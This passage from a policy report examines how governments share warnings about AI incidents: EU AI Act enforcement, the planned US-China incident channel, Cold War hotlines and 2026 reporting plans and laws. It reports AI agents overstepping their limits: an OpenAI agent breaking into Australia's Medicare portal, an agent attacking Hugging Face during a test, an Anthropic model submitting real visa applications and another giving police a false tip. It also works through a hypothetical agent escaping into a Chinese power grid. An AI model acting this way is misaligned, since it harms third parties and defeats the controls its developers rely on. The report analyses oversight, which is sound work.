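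There is also very little to report through the national route yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, including those defining which systems are high-risk. Most of them now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Until then, Article 73 appears to cover no systems, so nobody can know how quickly a Lithuanian warning would reach Latvia.

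### What the AI Office handles alone

The AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office also supervises AI systems whose supplier built the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. If a German start-up builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model, German authorities supervise the tool, while the AI Office supervises the model.

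This division gives national contact points little role in the cases that worry governments most. If an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic broke into a company's computers, the case would fall mainly to the AI Office, which supervises both the model and any product the developer builds on it. A national contact point might hear of the break-in first, especially if the victim is in its country, but its main job under the Act would be to pass the information on.

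Individuals can also file a complaint about an AI system directly with the AI Office, which can forward it to a national authority. People who work for or with a developer can report anonymously through a separate channel, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anonymous reporting could matter a great deal for incidents that a company would rather keep quiet.

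The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, run its own evaluations of a model and restrict the model's access to the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office's powers over models still in development are less clear. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release. But the New York Times found that the Act generally exempts testing before a release, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during such a test, so its status under the Act is unclear. The most serious AI incident of the year may have been outside the EU's strongest powers, even though it hit a company that many European developers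 use.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers within a month to request information from companies. It asked some developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Commission did not name these developers, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included some of the most advanced. The AI Office also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined its informal talks on compliance.

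Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, which is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday. Mätzler says the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", although he found them less simple than the title suggests. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

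*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This is closer to a contact official's job, since the Commission was asking on behalf of 27 countries about events that had crossed borders.

So far, no developer is publicly known to have changed or delayed a model because of these questions. The first sign of success may be an order to correct a problem rather than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, of the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects such orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

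### Whether the coordination is national or central

Almost all of the visible activity so far comes from the AI Office, which has put formal questions to more than 30 companies. No national contact point is publicly known to have passed a warning about a dangerous AI system to another state. The 11 states with a final designation are at grade 1 on the yardstick. Some of the other states may already answer messages, as the German office was preparing to do before it had a legal basis, and this would put them at grade 2 in practice.

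The AI Office has the power to obtain the kind of non-public information that grade 3 requires. But grade 3 also requires the information to be shared between states, and it is unclear how much of what the AI Office learns from developers reaches national authorities. The EU, as a member of the Network, could in principle also share some of it abroad, although the Act's confidentiality rules would limit this.

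The member states gave a central body the job of supervising the biggest developers, and that body is now doing it. A developer therefore answers one set of questions from Brussels instead of 27 different ones, and Estonia benefits from an investigation that it could not have carried out. A sceptic could fairly object that none of this is coordination between states, but these results matter more than whether the arrangement is called coordination.

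States also coordinate without contact points, through their representatives on the European AI Board. Government offices from Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece took part in the Board's September 2024 meeting, although none of these states had appointed an authority by June 2026. Officials in Brussels probably knew whom to call in these governments. The blank rows on the Commission's list therefore make these countries look more isolated than they were. A filled row also gives little information about how well an office works.

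### The critics' case and the value of a legal duty

Critics say the AI Office has too few people for its powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Two months later, the New York Times put the office's AI safety unit at about 40 people. The British institute has more than twice as many technical staff. Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, but the panel should help more with judgement than with daily testing.

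National supervision is also very fragmented. The law firm CMS warns in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that so many bodies may apply the law differently. Ireland alone has named 15. The Dutch draft law divides the work among existing regulators, on the reasoning that a financial supervisor understands AI in banking better than a new AI authority would. According to Mondaq's *Dutch Implementation Of The AI Act*, the draft would also require these regulators to agree on how to share information and interpret the Act. This seems sensible as long as people can quickly find the right regulator, which the contact point helps them do.

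The postponement is the critics' strongest evidence. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software by 16 months, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law's recitals list late national authorities and late technical standards among the reasons. Governments missed a deadline without penalty, and their lateness then helped to justify delaying the rules they were supposed to enforce. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also objects to the postponement, but because she thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that Brussels only delayed the rules without fixing this.

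Supporters can reply that a legal duty makes delay visible. Journalists could count 16 late governments in November 2026 only because the Act has a deadline, a list and a definition of what each state must do. Nobody could make such a count for the Network, whose members promised to cooperate "as appropriate". Lagodinsky and the 31 organisations could also point to a specific broken obligation, and the Commission can still take that breach to court.

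This advantage is real but has been weak in practice, because challenging a late state effectively depends on the Commission. Final designations rose from at most seven to 11 in 14 months without any known legal action, and nobody can tell how many of these would have happened without the duty. Sending formal notices to the remaining states would be a much better test of the duty's effect. If most of them named an authority within the two months they had to reply, low priority would explain much of the delay. If they didn't, the more likely causes would be a shortage of experts or, as in Estonia, doubts about having a national supervisor at all.

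## The United States and China: a channel for warnings about AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, even though each suspects the other of using AI against it. Unlike the governments connected by the EU's contact points, they do not share a law or a court. By late November, neither government appeared to have publicly named an office to run the channel.

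### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round.

President Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented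 the idea as a communication channel rather than a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls, which Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen, out of the talks. The official Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI but not the proposal.

By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, China had accepted. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House wrote that the countries had "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council wrote that they had agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". Both announced a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

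According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term SI, but the Chinese text kept AI. This is probably only a difference in vocabulary, since the Trump administration uses SI for all AI. A bigger problem is that neither text defines "incident".

Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks. Bessent and He lead the new dialogue as part of their trade negotiations, and they held its first session during the September talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This arrangement helps because the two men meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But neither the US Treasury nor a team of Chinese trade negotiators would normally investigate a computer break-in, and the people negotiating a tariff dispute would also have to keep the channel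 open during it.

### The Shenzhen meeting and the session due in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

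Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI risks but does not mention the incident channel. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change of tone, because Trump had said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

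It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"), reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, but there appears to be no public confirmation that they met that day. The governments also appear to have published no staffing, thresholds or procedures since mid-November. They may have met without announcing it at once, but China's commerce ministry confirmed the first session just one day after the September talks ended, so a long silence would be a bad sign.

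In early October, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people involved in the talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). It argued that the governments first had to agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what should follow if a government failed to report one. This is more demanding than the simple channel Bessent described, although the account does not speak officially for the Chinese government. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), by Gilad Abiri (2026) in the Chinese business publication Caixin, proposed a different topic, what developers must do before they release a system.

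### What earlier hotlines achieved

The best-known hotline, between Washington and Moscow, used teleprinters rather than a telephone. The two governments installed it after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between them took hours to arrive. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, which reduced the risk that a leader would misspeak or an interpreter would mishear. Each side delivered the keys for decoding its messages through its embassy, so an outsider could not easily fake a message. Operators sent test messages every hour.

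The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and the United States sent aircraft towards it. The Soviet Union, which backed Egypt, could have taken this for an American intervention. President Johnson used the line to explain that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Premier Kosygin passed the message on to the Egyptian president. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose, by letting one government explain an alarming event before the other misread it.

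The American record with China is worse. US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The two countries opened a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China declined the call, although people often describe it as unanswered. The Chinese defence ministry later said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

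The problem in 2023 was therefore that China treated the call as a political favour it could withhold in protest, not that the equipment failed. China had likewise suspended several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Some Chinese strategists also argue that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to take risks near China, and so encourage them to do it. Beijing could object to an AI channel on similar grounds if it thought the channel made it easier for American companies to run dangerous tests and apologise afterwards.

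### Why routine messages may matter more than the line

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow have handled more routine communication. The American and Soviet governments agreed to create them in 1987 and opened them in 1988. Their staff work around the clock and exchange notifications about missile launches, weapons movements and inspections. Under New START, the arms control treaty that took effect in 2011, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

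Most of these messages were routine, which is a large part of their value. They follow fixed formats, so a tired officer has less to translate or misunderstand. Regular traffic also reveals broken equipment or an absent colleague before an emergency does. A duty officer can receive a notification whatever the political climate, whereas a call between ministers needs approval from politicians who may want to show their anger.

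Routine messages also give each side a record of whether the other tells the truth. If the United States has announced 200 missile launches and all of them happened as described, Russia has some reason to believe the next announcement. Some of these exchanges can continue after a political break. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

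The centres also show that delivering a warning does not make the recipient admit anything or change course. In 2013 the American and Russian governments agreed to use them for warnings about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to tell Russia not to interfere in the coming election, and the message reached Moscow.

The United States and China have fewer routine messages to build on. China did notify the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, so such messages are possible. But the Russian notifications came mostly from treaties that specified what each side had to report. No such treaty exists for AI, so the two governments would have to create a routine themselves. They could start with weekly test messages and warnings about flaws in software that both countries use, then add short notices when an AI agent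 escapes a test without harming anyone abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, similarly told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a related point in *Before the first AI crisis*, calling for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. If the two governments never used the line, neither would know whether anyone was still at the other end.

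### What a working channel needs

The older systems suggest six requirements for an AI channel. The table compares these requirements with what the two governments had made public by late November 2026.

| Requirement | Why it matters | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| A named office on each side | The sender has to know whom to contact | Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but there is no named office for the channel |
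| Staff around the clock | Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington | None |
| A definition of what triggers a message | Otherwise each government decides alone what is worth reporting | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Translation | A careless word could turn an explanation into a threat | None |
| A way to authenticate the sender | An impostor could raise a false alarm, perhaps with a cloned voice | None |
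| An agreed first response | The recipient has to know what to do in the first hour | None, though Bessent has mentioned possible protocols |

Some of these gaps may be harmless. The governments may have arranged for translation without announcing it, and they should keep authentication details secret. But they would lose little by publishing the names of the offices and a rough definition of an incident, and companies would then know when to call.

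The definition of an incident is the hardest item to agree on. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If theft counts, the channel could quickly fill with accusations. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, and China denied the accusation. It would be better to leave such complaints to diplomats and reserve the channel for unfolding events that one side could mistake for an attack.

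Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said future talks could cover protocols for agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. The first subject suits an alert line well, but the second is mostly about prevention and probably belongs in the dialogue.

The channel has not yet publicly reached grade 1 on the yardstick, because it has no named office. After that, it could soon reach grade 2, which requires only one test message and a prompt reply.

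### An American agent in a Chinese power company

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a Friday evening in California. The agent escapes from its test network and gets into the control software of a power company in Guangdong, where it is Saturday morning.

The Chinese engineers may well notice the incident first. They would see strange logins from rented servers in the United States, and an attack on a power grid is what they would expect from a hostile government. The American company may have noticed nothing, as happened at first with OpenAI and the Australian health portal. In that case, the first message would be a question from Beijing. The American duty officer would need a list of contacts at the major developers who can be reached at weekends, and permission to tell them what the Chinese had seen.

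If the company notices first, it can stop the agent and call the US government, though no federal law requires it to report the incident. It could also write to the power company directly. But its lawyers would worry about admitting to a crime in China, and Chinese officials would not treat a company's e-mail as an assurance from the US government.

It is unclear who in Washington then has the authority to tell Beijing. Bessent leads the dialogue, NIST's testing centre could read the agent's logs, and the FBI would want to investigate. Someone would also have to ask the intelligence agencies whether the intrusion was an accident or one of their own operations. If these offices have not agreed in advance on who approves the message, sending it could easily take a whole weekend instead of an hour.

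Even a prompt message may not be believed, because a government that had ordered an attack would also say it was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

A rough calculation shows why the content of the message matters. Assume that, before any message arrives, an official in Beijing thinks there is a 70% chance of an accident and a 30% chance of an attack. He also thinks that Washington would send a plain denial after 95% of accidents and 60% of attacks. When the denial arrives, his estimate that it was an accident should rise to

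0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 79%.

That still leaves a chance of about one in five that the United States has attacked the grid. If the message also lists the stolen passwords, the agent's servers and every backdoor it left in the system, Chinese engineers can check this information within hours and use it to lock the agent out. A real attacker would rarely reveal this much, because doing so would end the attack. If the official thinks that only 10% of attackers would send such a message, while Washington would send it after 95% of accidents, his estimate of the chance that this was an accident rises to about 96%.

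The percentages are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on them. The more a liar would lose by sending a message, the more persuasive the message is. Promising to stop the agent at a set time would also help, if the agent then stopped. A record of accurate routine messages would help too, because it would make the official less suspicious before the crisis began.

Such a detailed message could harm even an honest sender by revealing how the agent works or which flaws it exploited, and intelligence agencies may want to keep those flaws for their own use. A government could also use the channel to blame a runaway agent for a deliberate intrusion, though it could probably do this only a few times before the other side stopped believing any of its messages.

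### Shared risks, rivalry and absent companies

Supporters of the channel do not assume that the two governments trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told The Straits Times that the governments need only acknowledge that they are vulnerable to the same things. He thinks designated contacts, classes of incidents and emergency procedures would help both sides establish the facts early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the governments could easily set up the channel but doubts they would use it effectively.

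Their rivalry is a good reason for that doubt. An American rule that further restricts China's access to AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). The next day, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Beijing simply wanted to "keep dragging things out and keep talking" at this year's summits.

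But a channel can be useful even between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other when they installed their hotline, and they wanted it because a misunderstanding would be so dangerous. If Beijing mainly wants to keep talking, that is less of a problem for a crisis line than for a trade deal. The serious risk is that China will suspend the channel during a quarrel, as it did with military talks. The link to the trade negotiations makes this more likely, since the next quarrel may well be about chips.

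A more basic problem is the lack of private-sector involvement, which Harjani named as a key gap in the plan. In 1967 Johnson knew where his aircraft were going because his own navy had sent them. In an AI incident, however, the developer has the logs and is often the only one who can explain why the agent acted as it did. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the Americans had intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but neither government's September announcement included this. Without such an arrangement, even well-staffed offices in both countries could spend the first day of a crisis without the information they need.

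### The understanding on military decisions

Another result of the Shenzhen meeting concerned military AI and has no direct connection to the incident channel. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He gave a narrower version in the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

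The first version could rule out an automatic gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, since people may be too slow to approve each shot. The second would allow the gun and prohibit only a large operation that a machine started by itself.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither version appears in a written statement from the talks. In the Chinese account, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning weapons or military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

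Biden and Xi had reached a narrower agreement in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments recorded this in their written accounts. The agreement covers one rare decision that involves very few people, so each side at least knows what the other has promised. "Control" is also stronger than "involved", which could describe an officer who approves whatever the computer recommends.

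Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI's advice unless their governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. The Shenzhen understanding does not define those decisions.

The 2024 statement probably changed little for the United States, which had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. China had not made such a commitment publicly before, so the statement had some value even if Chinese practice stayed the same. The 2026 understanding could be deeper in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, because armies have much more to gain from automating ordinary operations than from automating a nuclear launch. But it is easier to deny or reinterpret, since the only detailed account comes from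 one American official. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could agree to include the same sentence in both governments' accounts of the meeting, as Biden and Xi did in 2024.

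## Sharing reports of AI incidents between states

While the United States and China discussed an emergency line, other governments drafted plans to routinely share reports of AI incidents. The OpenAI agent's break-in at the Australian health portal shows that such plans could shorten some delays but not others.

### The Medicare break-in, step by step

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal publishes figures such as billing rates and the cost of medicines. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending and had failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence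 that it had reached patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament in November.

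| Date (Australian time) | What happened | What could have shortened the wait that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | Better monitoring by OpenAI or by the portal's operator |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | A duty on OpenAI to report by a deadline |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI e-mails a public mailbox | A named contact who answers at any hour |
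| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, finds the e-mail in a daily check | Quick access to OpenAI's engineers, perhaps through an American official |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | A rule within the Australian government on whom to tell |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | — |

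The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, and OpenAI told nobody in the Australian government for the first 83. The company took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

A contact official in Washington could not have shortened either period, because she could have warned Canberra only after hearing from OpenAI. A duty on the company to report the breach would have shortened the 29 days. With a limit of 72 hours from discovery, for example, the Australians would have heard by about 15 August. The 54 days before discovery would have stayed the same, because such a limit, like the EU's, starts only on discovery. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

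In September, however, a contact official could have saved several days. OpenAI's e-mail reporting a "security vulnerability" went to the mailbox that Services Australia keeps for members of the public who find security flaws, and the agency's staff handled it much like any other tip. They spent days confirming that the flaw was real and rated the incident "low" in impact. An American official with a known counterpart in Canberra could have said at once that OpenAI's agent had been inside the server, and named the engineers who had the logs. Instead, it was 17 September before the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, and the call was set for five days later.

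Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard even later. On the afternoon of 19 September, a staffer in Gallagher's office asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, whether the institute was involved. He said it wasn't and offered to contact it the following week. The staffer suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". This looks like a small case of symbolic adoption, because the stated reason for telling the institute was how the delay would look rather than what its testers could contribute. McDonald's team did have good reason to deal with the intrusion first, and the institute's head, Kate Conroy, was in touch with him soon afterwards.

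Australia's assistant minister for science and technology, Andrew Charlton, said companies must report incidents promptly, fully and to the right address, and that OpenAI had failed to do so, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* ("Australia tightens control over AI after OpenAI agent hacks government portal"). The government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law on reporting. Government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken any Australian law.

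### Three plans from the autumn of 2026

Within two months, governments proposed three plans for sharing reports of AI incidents, but none names an office that would send or receive the reports.

| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Singapore's pilot | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September | 28 October | 9 November |
| Who has signed | Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission | Nobody yet | Six states and ten companies |
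| What officials would do | Coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents | Agree on categories, then test a secure exchange | Strengthen early warnings and study a new mechanism |
| What stays confidential | Not addressed | Sensitive security and commercial information | Sensitive test results and whistleblowers' reports |
| Timetable | None | None | None known for incident reports |
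| Money or penalties | None | None announced | None known |

Only five of the Network's ten members signed the September call: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Press counts of the signatories differ. The official list from the President of the Republic of Finland has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. Another country may have joined by then, since the statement is open to new endorsements.

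The call mentions sharing incident reports in half a sentence. The leaders did not define a serious incident or decide who would receive the reports. Hindustan Times noted that governments would still have to negotiate such details. When the call appeared with Albanese's name on it, his office had known about the Medicare breach for two days. He made the breach public two days later. The delay was not long, but it shows that a leader can sincerely support shared reporting while his own staff are still deciding what to disclose.

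Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the most practical proposal of the three at an online meeting of leaders that Finland and Norway hosted. Participants would first agree on categories of incident and which details to record. They would then look for a secure way to exchange reports, pilot it, and only then decide whether a broader arrangement would work. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) reports that he wanted accounts from governments, businesses and other users of AI, because most current information comes from developers.

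Wong also wanted to include near misses, failures that happened to cause no harm, an idea he took from aviation. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. People report their mistakes partly because NASA cannot punish them. Singapore's pilot program would need a similar separation between collecting reports and enforcing rules, since few hospitals will voluntarily report an embarrassing failure to the office that inspects them.

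Finland and Norway announced that experts from interested countries would continue the discussion, but they gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

**The Paris Call.** French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, including the leaders of Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, but BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, names only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as state signatories. All but France had already signed in September, so the Paris Call added little government support. It did add ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, though not Google or Meta.

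The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Governments plan to open secure channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public repository, drawing on the Network's work. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments.

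### A state can pass on only what it receives

All three plans depend on governments learning of incidents they can share. A government can learn of an incident from the developer, the victim, an employee who speaks up, or its own investigation. The Medicare portal is a useful case for testing which of these would have worked.

The victim hadn't noticed the breach, so Singapore's pilot would have had nothing to circulate until OpenAI's e-mail arrived. The pilot is better suited to failures that users see first. If a bank's AI assistant sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the bank will know, but the developer may never hear of it. A whistleblower channel could have worked in the Medicare case between 12 August and 10 September, when some OpenAI employees knew about the breach and the Australian government didn't. But one of those employees would have had to decide within four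 weeks that the company was taking too long, and risk their career over a breach that seemed minor.

That leaves the developer as the most reliable source in cases like this one. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and neither government signed the September call or the Paris Call. The rest of the world's ability to share reports of incidents that begin with a developer therefore depends heavily on what American and Chinese law requires companies to report at home.

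### The White House demand of 9 October

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. Separately, an Anthropic model gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

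The next day, the leaders of the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, adding that this was "not optional". The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), cites no statute and specifies no penalty. It does not define "incident", so each company has to decide for itself whether an event counts.

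The statement is best understood as a political demand. The task force's leaders tied it to an agreement between the president and AI companies. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes that agreement as voluntary. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of building a system for companies to report breaches and other problems. Two days later it was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). This suggests that no binding rule existed yet. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

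A demand without legal force can still be effective. The administration had already used export controls against Anthropic in June, and few companies would want to hide a serious incident from officials who can do that again. Law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can also gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. The accord may also uncover incidents that companies would otherwise miss or conceal. The companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) ("Who will watch over artificial intelligence?").

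None of this obliges the US government to warn anyone abroad. The task force's leaders wrote in their statement about protecting federal systems, national security and Americans. They also told Anthropic to be open with the "entities involved", which could include a foreign agency. But if a company reported a break-in at a Portuguese hospital only to the US government, the statement would not require American officials to tell the Portuguese government.

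### State laws, pending bills and China

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

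However, California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and there is no public sign that the agent deceived OpenAI, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it in California. Even a reportable incident might not reach Canberra, since the law lets the office forward reports to the federal government and other state bodies but does not mention foreign governments.

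New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a law, but its reporting deadline is unconfirmed.

Two bills in Congress could change how AI incidents are reported. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. Its sponsors were responding to the attack on Hugging Face, which the bill may not cover because the attack began in a test with an unreleased model. The bill might not cover the Medicare breach for similar reasons. The other bill, the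 FRONTIER Act, would stop U.S. states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but has not published the text.

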